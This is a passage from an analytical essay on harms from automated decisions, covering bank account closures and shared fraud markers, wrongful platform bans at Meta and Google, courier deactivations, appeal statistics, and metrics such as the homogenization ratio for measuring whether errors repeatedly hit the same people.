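Suspicious activity reports are confidential, but banks share other records of customers they have dropped. Many US banks tell ChexSystems, a consumer-reporting company, when they close an account over suspected fraud or unpaid overdrafts. ChexSystems generally keeps these entries for five years. A bank that turns someone down because of an entry must say so, and the applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute the entry. He may therefore find out what his first bank recorded about him after a second bank turns him down.

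The UK's main equivalent is Cifas, a fraud-prevention body whose members include banks, insurers and phone companies. A member can place a marker against someone who has not been charged with anything if it has enough evidence to report the matter to the police. The marker can remain for up to six years. Cifas tells its members not to refuse people automatically because of a marker, but a bank with plenty of other applicants has little reason to investigate someone who has one. A person who disputes a marker can complain to the member and to Cifas, and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The ombudsman has ordered banks to remove markers when the banks could not show that the customer knowingly took part in a fraud. These disputes often involve students and other young people who let someone else's money pass through their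 accounts.

If several banks refuse the same person, their refusals can seem to confirm the suspicion independently, even when they are all based on one marker.

Meanwhile the customer's income and bills still depend on the account. Say an employee earns $3,000 a month, and her bank closes the account two days before payday. Her wages go back to her employer, and her rent and automatic credit card payments fail. If the card payment is 30 days late, the lender can report it, and it can stay on her credit report for seven years. If no bank will take her and she cashes her pay cheques at a shop that charges 2%, she loses $60 a month, or $720 a year. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) accepts that customers may struggle to find another provider even with two months' notice, but regulators have not counted how many suffer losses like hers.

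### Finsbury Park Mosque

Reports are secret, so it is hard to find a case that outsiders can follow to its end. One such case became public because Finsbury Park Mosque, a charity in north London, sued over an entry in a shared database.

In July 2014 HSBC wrote to the mosque that it would close the account because the mosque fell outside the bank's "risk appetite". The letter gave no details. The mosque had become notorious because of the preacher Abu Hamza, whom courts later convicted of terrorism offences. But he had lost his position there in 2003, and new trustees had been in charge since 2005. The mosque said that other banks then turned it down as well.

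In 2015 BBC journalists found that World-Check, a database that banks use to screen their customers, listed the mosque in its terrorism category. The entry relied on allegations from before the change of trustees. The mosque sued the database's owner, Thomson Reuters, for defamation. In February 2017, two and a half years after HSBC's letter, the company apologised in the High Court and agreed to pay £10,000 in damages plus legal costs.

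HSBC did not cite World-Check, so the link between the entry and the closure is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The mosque won because journalists told it about the entry, and it had lawyers and an organisation that could survive the wait. World-Check mostly lists individuals, and a person in the same position might never find out what the banks had read.

### Errors, bank policies and immigration enforcement

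A customer can lose an account even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, a bank may refuse to serve coal companies on principle and apply that policy correctly to every coal company. Such a closure is adverse, and one may think the policy is wrong, but better software would not prevent it.

*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) summarises an October 2026 report by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest US banks. "Debanking" means cutting customers off from banking, and in American politics it often implies that the bank disliked their views. The OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. It found that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine banks had policies that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business.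 The restricted industries included coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets. One bank had refused to help a firearms company sell shares to the public because of the company's policies on gun sales.

The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, called this "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had discriminated. His claim is stronger than the finding that their policies may have led to refusals, and it does not show how many people lost accounts. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) describes experts who see political motives behind the report, which followed an executive order by President Trump. According to Banking Dive, the law professor Adam Levitin had already dismissed the preliminary findings of December 2025, writing that the OCC had found closer scrutiny of some businesses but no evidence of denied services. The final report drew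 on more documents, so his criticism may not apply to all of it. The final report offers little evidence about automated error.

The categories can overlap. American Banker's *OCC says banks limited ties to controversial sectors*, which covers the same preliminary findings, describes banks that cited financial crime when they turned away cryptocurrency firms. An outsider cannot easily tell whether such a bank had evidence against the customer or disliked the whole industry.

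Immigration enforcement is another cause of closures. On 5 June 2026, FinCEN and other US regulators issued an advisory on payments to people without permission to work. According to *Federal Attack on Immigrant Banking and Credit*, by the consumer-law group NCLC, its warning signs include opening an account with an individual taxpayer identification number when the applicant has no verified lawful immigration status. The US tax authority issues these numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. A bank that programs this warning sign into its software may flag the same person repeatedly, as the payment rule did to the nurse, and other banks following the advisory may flag that person too. Some people with these numbers are in the country lawfully, and a rule that checked only for the number would also flag them. The CFPB issued separate guidance on lending the same day. NCLC's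 *New CFPB Advisory Telling Banks To Consider Immigration Status* argues that this guidance created no new legal requirement, but a cautious bank may still respond to it.

UK law requires banks to close some accounts because of the holder's immigration status, and banks check customers against a Home Office list of people who are not allowed to have an account. In 2016 the chief inspector of borders and immigration examined the cases of 169 people whom banks had refused because of the list, and found that about a tenth should not have been on it. The errors were in the government's data, so a bank would have repeated them even if it had matched every name correctly.

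### How many people lose accounts

*As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that more than 20,000 US consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months. Experts blame the government's immigration policies, but the number alone cannot confirm this judgement about the banks' motives. The figure is also unlikely to be a full national count, because banks and regulators do not report one.

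Most other US figures come from complaints. A Senate Banking Committee analysis counted 8,056 complaints over three years from people who said a bank had improperly closed their deposit account, and another 3,899 from people who could not open one. The analysis suggests that millions might be affected because, in the CFPB's experience, few people with a problem complain. That is probably true, but the total can't be estimated without knowing what fraction complain. More than half the complaints concerned the four largest banks, but those banks also have a very large number of customers.

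Complaints are even weaker evidence of the reasons for closures. Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025) describes a Reuters search of 8,361 detailed complaints since 2012, which found the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian" in only 35, about 0.4%. The low count suggests that political closures are uncommon, but customers can complain only about reasons they know or suspect, and many banks give none. This evidence will also become scarcer. Berry's *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026) reports that the bureau plans to stop publishing customers' own descriptions of their complaints because it considers them one-sided.

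British data are somewhat better. Figures that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, released under freedom of information law show closures rising from about 45,000 in 2016-17 to over 343,000 in 2021-22. For its 2023 review, *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures*, the FCA asked 34 firms about closures, suspensions and refusals, after Coutts, a private bank, closed the accounts of the politician Nigel Farage. Firms reported four cases, and four more complaints, that mentioned political or other opinions, but the FCA concluded that no accounts had been closed solely because of political beliefs, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Farage-inspired de-banking review reveals zero accounts closed solely due to political beliefs* (2023). In both 2023 and 2024, the FCA found that by far the most common reasons for an adverse action were dormancy and concerns about financial crime.

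It is unknown how many of these closures automation caused. A firm that reports "financial crime concerns" may have acted on a software alert, a call from the police or a customer's failure to send identity documents. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *UK Financial Conduct Authority Reports on Payment Account Access and Closures*, notes that the FCA found the data on account access limited or unclear. The FCA also heard concerns that vulnerable customers fare worse. The published figures count accounts and complaints rather than people, so they don't show whether the same person lost accounts at several banks.

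### Notice and explanation

US banks can generally close an account for any reason and without notice, as the OCC tells consumers on its website. The joint statement of September 2026 did not change this. The law firm Sidley says the statement creates no duty to explain a closure, but that banks can no longer use the secrecy of reports as an excuse for not explaining. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should make explanations compulsory. A duty to disclose only the underlying facts would be compatible with the secrecy rules as regulators now describe them, although banks would still worry about teaching criminals how to avoid detection.

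The UK has gone further. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) requires a bank that closes an account opened on or after 28 April 2026 to give 90 days' notice and reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. The bank must also explain how to complain, including any right to go to the ombudsman. Most existing customers won't benefit until they open a new account, because the minimum notice for older accounts is still two months and these regulations generally don't require reasons for closing them, apart from special rules for basic accounts.

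The exceptions matter most for people whom software has flagged. A bank need not give any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone used the account in connection with a serious crime, or if it cannot complete its identity and background checks. The Treasury first proposed a stricter test of reasonable belief, but relaxed it after the industry objected that it would be too hard for banks to meet. A bar owner with a new account in London would get 90 days' notice and a proper explanation if his bank had decided that bars were unprofitable, but he might get neither if it had reasonable grounds to suspect him of laundering his Monday takings.

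## Tracing the harm of platform account bans

A platform that disables an account may delete everything the customer kept there, whereas a bank that closes one normally returns the balance. A Google account can hold someone's email, photographs and documents, and they may also use it to sign in to unrelated websites. A shop's Instagram followers are in effect its customer list, which the owner cannot take elsewhere. Assessors who treat a ban like the removal of a post will badly underestimate its harm.

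### From a removed post to a ban

Platforms receive too many posts for people to read, so they rely on classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. If the score is high enough, software may remove the post without human review. Less certain cases can go to a human reviewer.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may then add a strike to the user's account. Under Meta's *Counting strikes*, strikes expire after a year, and Meta doesn't count most violations in posts more than 90 days old. For most violations on Facebook, the first strike brings a warning, and the second to sixth bring limits on features such as posting in groups. At the seventh, the user cannot post or comment for a day, rising to 30 days by the tenth. Meta disables the accounts of people who keep breaking its rules after that.

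The thresholds are unclear because, under Meta's *Disabling accounts*, five strikes may lead to either a 30-day restriction or a ban. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, criticised this contradiction on 4 June 2026 in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent account ban. It also found that Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations. Meta stops users from broadcasting live, but only people with more than 1,000 followers can do that. Someone with fewer followers could therefore get close to a permanent ban without feeling much of a penalty.

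Because the penalties depend on the number of strikes and not on the share of posts that earned them, they fall hardest on people who post a lot. If software wrongly strikes one in every 1,000 legitimate posts, someone who posts 200 times a year can expect a wrongful strike every five years. A shop that posts and comments 10,000 times a year can expect ten a year, enough for the 30-day restriction. Its owner then loses a month of trade, although this is not a concentration of errors as defined earlier, since the shop gets more wrongful strikes only because it posts more.

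Some violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, lead to an immediate ban, which the Board calls the "one and done" track. Meta may also disable accounts for liking or saving forbidden content, or for belonging to a group that it removed under its more severe policies. Members could therefore lose their accounts if Meta removed such a group by mistake. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that Meta acknowledged in June 2025 that it had banned some Facebook groups in error, but it does not report that any members lost their accounts as a result.

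### How one ban reaches other accounts

Meta's *Account Integrity* policy lets the company disable any account that has the same owner as one it has already disabled, or that has a "close linkage" to a network that breaks its rules. Users often link their accounts themselves. Platforms can also infer a link from a shared phone number, device or payment card, but the inference may be wrong if, for example, two brothers share a tablet.

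Platforms have good reason to extend bans to linked accounts, because a banned swindler can open a new account in minutes. But doing so also multiplies the effect of a mistake. According to Meta figures reported by TechIssuesToday, the company's child-safety enforcement in 2025 removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for violations and another 500,000 linked accounts on Facebook and Instagram, or almost four linked accounts for every account with a violation. Most of these bans may well have been right, but where the original ban was wrong, the bans on linked accounts probably were too.

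*Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules* (Muffett, 2025) reproduces a BBC report about David, from Aberdeen. Instagram suspended him on 4 June 2025 over an alleged breach of its child-exploitation rules. He appealed the same day. Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts.

A ban on someone's private account can also affect their work. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin. In May he found that he had lost the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of a project that lends equipment to queer and trans artists, because Meta had banned the Facebook account linked to both. Soza Martínez says that the email about the ban gave no specific reason, and that when he clicked the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was already checking his documents, although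 he had not sent any.

Bans may one day spread between companies the way fraud markers spread between banks. The Oversight Board wants platforms to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. This would help people who are threatened, since the same attacker often uses several platforms. The Board's outline covers how to share information about a threat but doesn't mention sending a correction if the first platform was wrong.

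### A father's medical photographs

The best-known wrongful ban began in February 2021, when a father in San Francisco, whom the New York Times called only Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the pictures to Google's cloud storage, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Two days later Google disabled his account.

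Mark lost his email, his contacts and his photographs of his son's first years. Google was also his mobile phone provider, so he lost his number and could not receive the security codes he needed to get into other accounts. The police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred. The detective had been unable to reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore the account. When the Times published the story in August 2022, eighteen months after the ban, Google said it stood by its decision.

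Google said its human reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the pictures, and it also objected to an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. A reviewer who sees only the images may have little chance of recognising a medical photograph, so adding a human reviewer does not help much unless the reviewer also hears from the parent.

### The Meta bans since 2025

From about May 2025, large numbers of Facebook and Instagram users complained of wrongful bans, many of them for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. Yassmine Boussihmed, who has a dress shop in Eindhoven, lost an Instagram profile with over 5,000 followers that she had spent five years building, and then lost clients. Meta restored her accounts about four months later, in the week that the BBC asked about her, but suspended her personal account again five minutes after restoring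 it.

A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, had a similar experience but faced a worse accusation. Instagram banned him in May under its child-exploitation policy. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologised for the mistake. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Meta banned him from Instagram again, and from Facebook too. Facebook restored his account after two days. He felt isolated and feared that the police would come to his door.

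Similar reports have continued in 2026. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation whose cases include Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March, Meta flagged their accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her that she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, had her accounts seized by hackers and then deleted by Meta over alleged child-exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened.

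Private users can lose a great deal without losing any income. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on Canadian news reports, describes how Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September. She appealed and within minutes received a message that the case was closed. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, was locked out of his patient support groups for 12 days. He described those groups as his lifeline, so an assessor who judged the harm only by the length of his ban, as brief and reversible, would underestimate it.

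A reputation can take longer to recover than an account. PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, lost its Instagram page, and its founder told Ströbele Romero that festivals began to question whether the organisation was stable and that some stopped replying.

None of this evidence shows how many bans were wrongful. Reporters choose striking cases, and people could sign the petition against Meta's practices, which has more than 60,000 signatures, without having lost an account. A company may also restore an account after a journalist calls just to avoid bad publicity, so a restoration doesn't always prove a mistake. Ryan's case is stronger because Instagram admitted the error. Meta denied in 2025 that Facebook or Instagram had a wider problem. In July 2026 its spokesman said that its new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations.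 He also said that older tools had made the five bans the Times asked about.

### Drivers and couriers

For people who find work through an app, a ban amounts to dismissal. *Tracking of Real Algorithmic Harms in California as Enforcement Continues* (2025), by the US privacy group EPIC, describes ride-hailing companies that use AI to remove drivers without an effective appeal, and reports that Black, Latino and immigrant drivers are the worst affected. This is an advocate's one-paragraph summary of someone else's research, and it gives no rate. Two European cases offer more detail.

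Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, worked for Uber Eats from 2019. The app checked his identity by comparing a selfie with his profile picture, and he complained that he was asked for selfies several times a day. In 2021 the company removed his access to the app, citing "continued mismatches". He brought a discrimination claim with support from his union and Britain's equality regulator, and Uber settled it in March 2024. Uber described his loss of access as temporary, said that automated face checks had not caused it, and said that it had robust human review.

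Frequent checks can make even a fairly accurate system risky for a worker. If the software wrongly rejects a face 1% of the time, a courier who takes three selfies a day for 200 days can expect six rejections. If it does worse with darker skin, as some face-recognition systems have, a Black courier can expect more. That higher risk stays with him because his face doesn't change, just as the nurse's risk persists because she sends money abroad every month.

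In the second case, Uber had removed several drivers for alleged fraud. Uber maintained that people had reviewed the decisions, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them, so they counted as automated under European data-protection law. The ruling came about two and a half years after the drivers' union announced the case.

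### What appeals reveal about errors

Reversal rates are the easiest figures to find. According to the European Commission, users in the EU contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems over roughly two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Most of these disputes concerned posts rather than accounts.

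People who appeal are not a random sample of banned users, so reversal rates of 30% or 52% do not show how often platforms make mistakes. Suppose a platform bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly banned users and 5% of the other 9,000 appeal, there are 500 + 450 = 950 appeals. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they reverse 500 bans, or 53% of those appealed, although only 10% of all the bans were wrong.

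The reversal rate can also understate how many bans were wrong. If the platform runs those 950 appeals through the same software that made the bans, and the software corrects only a tenth of its mistakes, the platform reverses 50 bans, or about 5% of those appealed. A low reversal rate may mean that the bans were accurate or that the appeals process missed most of the mistakes.

Many people with a good case never appeal. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* explains that first-time violators of many policies can either appeal or complete a short exercise that removes the strike. A sensible user who did nothing wrong might choose the exercise because it is sure to remove the strike, and the mistake would then not appear among the successful appeals. Meta's *Restored content* notes that the company also corrects some errors that nobody appealed.

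A random sample of all decisions avoids these problems. Meta's *Precision* describes how the company samples content it has acted on, has people check it against the rules, and estimates the share that broke them. By this measure, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta's own checkers therefore judged roughly one in eleven removals on Facebook to be wrong.

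Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which is a more flattering figure. Both figures can be true, because this one is a share of all posts and the other is a share of removals. HMRC's two error rates for Child Benefit differed in the same way.

Neither figure covers disabled accounts. Facebook told the Oversight Board years ago that it tracked error rates separately for moderators and automation, but it refused to share them. Nobody can convert the recent claim of 13% fewer mistakes into a number of people without knowing how many wrongful bans human staff would have made.

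### What EU law gives a banned user

When a platform suspends or closes an account, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automation. Ströbele Romero found that Meta often tells users only that they broke a rule, not which one. Meta told her outlet that its explanations comply with the law.

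Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. Meta announced in March 2026 that people would still play a key role in its most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Meta did not answer when Ströbele Romero's outlet asked whether the company guaranteed human oversight of those appeals.

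A user who loses the complaint can go to a certified dispute body under Article 21 without giving up the right to sue. InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) explains that the platform usually pays for the process and must cooperate, but doesn't have to follow the decision. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Someone who wants old photographs back may be able to wait that long, but a shop that sells through Instagram could fail before then.

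Complaints to regulators suggest that platforms often fail to respect users' right to be given reasons. InternetUA reports that Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the DSA in 2025, most commonly about restrictions on accounts and services without adequate reasons. The regulator opened 26 proceedings.

### Counting violations but not mistakes

Meta keeps a running total of each user's alleged violations, and users can see their own history on a page called Account Status. If Meta finds that a strike was wrong, it removes the strike so that it won't count against the user in future. But the total is then the same for a user whom Meta has wrongly struck and cleared eight times as for one it has never struck.

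Meta's published rules on strikes, restrictions and bans do not mention a count of the mistakes Meta has made against each user. Meta may keep one internally, but if it had a record of Ryan's first wrongful ban, that record did not prevent the second.

Meta's cross-check programme, which gives extra review to posts by certain prominent or sensitive accounts, is a partial exception. In its replies to the Oversight Board, Meta committed to using its data on "historically over-enforced entities" to reduce errors, and said specialised reviewers monitor such accounts. It also described corrections for reputable publishers that its spam filter wrongly flags because they post so often. Meta can therefore recognise when its software repeatedly makes the same mistake about an account. But users cannot apply for cross-check, and Meta does not plan to tell people they are in it.

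In the same replies, Meta refused to base new decisions on past overturn rates, for example for content in a particular language, because this could create an assumption of guilt before anyone had reviewed the post. That concern is reasonable for a record of violations, but a record of cleared accusations would create an assumption of innocence. A criminal could exploit that by buying an old account with a clean history. Using the record only to send the next accusation to a human reviewer would reduce this risk.

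European law has the same imbalance. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to suspend, for a reasonable time and after a warning, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The platform must consider the number of such items, their share of the user's posts, their seriousness and, where possible, the user's intent. This is fairer than a bare count of strikes, because it would distinguish the busy shop from someone who posts little besides illegal content. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently make manifestly unfounded ones. But the DSA doesn't require a platform to count the unfounded actions it has taken against a user.

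Outsiders cannot count bans per person either. The European Commission runs a public database of platforms' statements of reasons, with billions of entries. An entry can show that a platform suspended or closed an account and whether it used automation, but the law forbids platforms to include personal data, and the entries carry no code for the user. Researchers can therefore count the account suspensions on a given day but cannot tell whether several affected the same person. The entries also do not record later reversals. A code linking each user's entries would let researchers count bans per person, but it might also let people identify someone whose ban was already public.

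In its June decision, the Oversight Board asked platforms to let users see and download their past violations, and to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule. It did not ask them to publish how many bans turned out to be wrong, so this gap remains. The decision was a pilot without formal recommendations, and the Board still cannot hear appeals from banned users. The more than 750 public comments, largely from people complaining about their own bans, show strong demand for such appeals.

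### The case for banning first

The Board upheld the ban it reviewed, and the case shows why platforms need to act quickly. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had already restricted his account ten times, but only from live broadcasting. It acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. It then disabled his linked accounts as well, including two that had also targeted her. The Board's main criticism of Meta's response to the threats was that it was too slow.

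The stakes are higher still when children are at risk. In the last three months of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases. Over 660,000 of those reports concerned inappropriate interactions with children, which include attempts to meet and harm a child. Giving a suspected abuser the month's notice that HMRC now gives parents would be reckless.

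Acting quickly also matters in fraud cases. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts connected to scam centres in 2025. Suppose one such account messages 500 people an hour, and one in 1,000 loses $2,000. If the account stays open for a day while someone investigates, 12 victims would lose a total of $24,000. Even if only one in ten flagged accounts is a scam account, suspending a flagged account for that day would prevent an average loss of $2,400, far more than most innocent users would lose from a day's suspension.

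The same calculation does not justify a permanent ban, because the suspension has already stopped the messages. A careful review at that point does not harm potential victims, while mistakenly deleting the account could make a family like the Hansons lose their business. The Board suggested temporary suspensions and a read-only mode for some violations. Google could have removed Mark's pictures, reported them and stopped him from sharing files, and still let him receive the detective's email.

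## Measuring whether errors fall on the same people

Even if Meta kept a list of the mistakes affecting each user, it would still have to work out whether some users were affected repeatedly more often than chance would explain. Any system that makes enough errors will hit some people two or three times by chance, and their stories will sound just as bad as those of people the system consistently gets wrong. An assessor therefore calculates how many people would be hit repeatedly by chance and compares that with the actual number.

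### From a table of errors to a count for each person

The calculation starts from a table that Toups and colleagues call the failure matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each decision or decision-maker. A cell contains 1 if the decision about that person was wrong and 0 if it was right. The payments company's table has 1,000,000 rows and a column for each of the year's 50 checks.

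The average of a column is the error rate of one check. The sum of a row is the number of errors that one person suffered. If F(i, j) is the cell for person i and decision j, and there are k decisions, the person's count is:

X(i) = F(i, 1) + F(i, 2) + … + F(i, k)

Moving the 1s within a column can change the row totals without changing any error rate, so you can't tell from the company's 0.2% whether errors fall on the same people.

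The simplest summary of the counts is the share borne by the worst-hit:

share of the worst-hit 2% = errors suffered by the 2% of people with the highest counts ÷ all errors

This share is easy to explain to a manager, but it looks alarming whenever errors are rare. If the company's 100,000 wrongful stops fall at random on a million customers, about 905,000 customers have none, so fewer than 10% bear all of them. The share means little unless it is compared with the share expected by chance.

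The variance-to-mean ratio has that comparison built in. If m is the average count per person, the ratio is:

variance-to-mean ratio = average of (X(i) − m)² ÷ m

The ratio is about 1 when everyone faces the same small risk at every check and one error doesn't make the next more likely. A higher value means that errors are concentrated on some people. If the same 2,000 customers were stopped at all 50 of their checks, for example, the ratio would be about 50. A value below 1 means that errors are spread more evenly than they would be by chance, which could happen if a company stopped checking customers it had just cleared.

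### The payments company's year

Suppose first that every customer faces the same 0.2% risk of a wrongful stop at each of 50 checks. There are 19,600 ways to pick three checks out of 50, so the chance of exactly three wrongful stops is 19,600 × 0.002³ × 0.998⁴⁷, or about 0.014%. Including the chance of four or more, about 150 customers in a million would be wrongly stopped at least three times.

Now suppose 2% of customers, people like the nurse who sends money abroad, face a 4% risk per check, and everyone else faces about 0.122%. The average risk is still 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.122% = 0.2%, and the company still makes 100,000 wrongful stops, but about 6,500 customers are now wrongly stopped three or more times.

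| Wrongful stops in the year | Customers if risk is equal | Customers if 2% face high risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 904,700 | 924,400 |
| One | 90,700 | 61,900 |
| Two | 4,500 | 7,200 |
| Three or more | 150 | 6,500 |

Fewer people have any trouble in the second case, so a company that counted affected customers would think it had improved. The 20,000 high-risk customers have an expected two stops each, or 40,000 in total, which is 40% of all expected stops.

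The variance-to-mean ratio rises from about 1.0 with equal risk to about 1.7 with unequal risk. With equal risk, the variance is 0.0998 and the mean is 0.1. With unequal risk, the mean is still 0.1, but the variance is about 0.172, of which about 0.098 comes from chance and about 0.074 from the difference between the two groups. Among a million customers, chance shifts the ratio by only about 0.001, so it could not plausibly explain a ratio of 1.7. Among 100 customers with ten stops in total, chance could easily shift the ratio by 0.1 or more, so a small firm would need several years of data.

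The company can see who has had the most stops, but not who is high-risk. In the unequal case, the 2% of customers with the most stops account for about 44% of all stops. Even if everyone's risk were equal, the top 2% would account for about 25% by chance, so quoting the 44% without this baseline exaggerates the problem.

The counts still help identify the people concerned. All but about 30 of the 6,500 customers with three or more stops belong to the high-risk group, compared with fewer than one in ten of those with a single stop. A third wrongful stop is therefore strong evidence that something about the customer keeps triggering the rule.

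### When every system fails the same person

Someone who needs one bank account, or one job, cares less about the number of refusals than about whether anybody says yes. The homogenization ratio, which Bommasani and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how often nobody does. If k systems have failure rates f₁ to fₖ, it is:

homogenization ratio = share of people whom every system fails ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

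The denominator is the share of people that all the systems would fail if their failures were independent. In the earlier example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three reject the same pair, the actual share is 20% and the ratio is 25. If no candidate is rejected by all three, the ratio is 0. A ratio of 1 means that failures coincide as often as expected by chance.

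Dividing by the expected share keeps errors from looking concentrated merely because the systems fail many people. Bommasani and colleagues considered the covariance, which for two systems subtracts the expected share instead of dividing by it. Its size depends more directly on the failure rates, so it is harder to compare between settings.

The homogenization ratio does not count anyone who is accepted even once, including someone refused nine times out of ten. It is not useful for the payments company, where even a high-risk customer has almost no chance of being wrongly stopped 50 times out of 50. An assessor would use the variance-to-mean ratio for repeated checks by one organisation, and the homogenization ratio for several providers when one acceptance is enough.

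### Experiments with shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components makes systems fail the same people. They trained models to predict different facts about each person. With US census records, for instance, one model predicted whether someone had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance. The researchers trained the models either all on the same sample of people or each on a separate sample of the same size from the same population. They repeated this 25 times for each setting and tried four kinds of model.

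Sharing data usually made the models fail the same people more often, but on the census data the difference sometimes vanished or reversed. The models' error rates were nearly identical whether or not they shared data, so a buyer comparing only accuracy could not have told in which set all the models were more likely to fail the same person.

The tests of shared models gave less clear results. The researchers had models predict from photographs of celebrities whether each person wore earrings or a necklace. Some models were adapted from CLIP, a large image model, and others were trained from scratch. The researchers expected the CLIP versions to fail the same people more often, but the models trained from scratch did. This may be because they had seen only the celebrity photographs and had all picked up the same quirks, whereas CLIP had also learned from a much larger collection.

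Failures also coincided more when developers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it than when they retrained the whole model. Tests with the language model RoBERTa gave a similar result, but the texts came from unrelated collections, so the researchers could compare only groups, not individuals. If two banks use the same underlying model, that is therefore a reason to measure whether they refuse the same people, but it doesn't prove that they do.

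### Commercial systems that fail together

Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems using records from an earlier audit, which had run the systems on eleven standard datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. The systems recognised spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text, with three competing systems for each task.

On DIGIT, a set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, Microsoft's system failed on 21.7%, IBM's on 25.9% and Google's on 47.2%. If the failures had been independent, all three would have failed on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472, or about 2.7%. They actually failed together on 12.9%, a homogenization ratio of about 4.9. The joint failure rate could not have exceeded 21.7%, the lowest of the three individual rates. In about three-fifths of the cases where Microsoft's system failed, switching to either competitor would not have helped.

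Shared failures exceeded the rate expected by chance in all eleven datasets, but the size of the ratio of observed to expected failures can mislead. On another speech dataset, FLUENT, the three systems failed on 1.9%, 2.5% and 8.1% of inputs, so chance predicts almost no shared failures. All three failed on about 1%, which makes the ratio roughly 260. Users of systems like those tested on DIGIT were still much more likely to have every system fail them. An assessor should report the rate of systemic failure alongside the ratio.

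When systems improved, they corrected disproportionately few of the cases that their competitors also failed. Toups and colleagues examined every instance in which a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. Cases that both competitors had failed made up 27% of those the system could have corrected, but on average only 10% of those it did correct. When Amazon's sentiment system improved on a dataset called WAIMAI, it fixed 78 cases that all three systems had failed and created 78 new ones.

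A possible explanation is that some cases, such as noisy recordings, are hard for every system. To test this, the researchers fitted a model in which every system's failure rate rises from f to (1 + Δ) × f on a share α of cases and is correspondingly lower on the rest. The payments example has the same structure, with α = 0.02 and Δ = 19. The model matched the audit only if about a quarter of all cases were around 3.5 times harder than average, which the researchers considered rather extreme.

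The second test used 656 photographs of skin lesions, with biopsies to show which were malignant. Two diagnostic models failed together no more often than chance predicts on lesions that two dermatologists had both judged correctly, but more often than chance predicts on lesions that both dermatologists had misjudged. Difficulty clearly explains part of the pattern, but it doesn't make the outcome any better for a patient whom every model misdiagnoses.

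The dermatologists' mistakes coincided even more than the models' did, so replacing software with people would not necessarily spread errors across more patients, though it might change who suffers them. The two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected for the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin tone.

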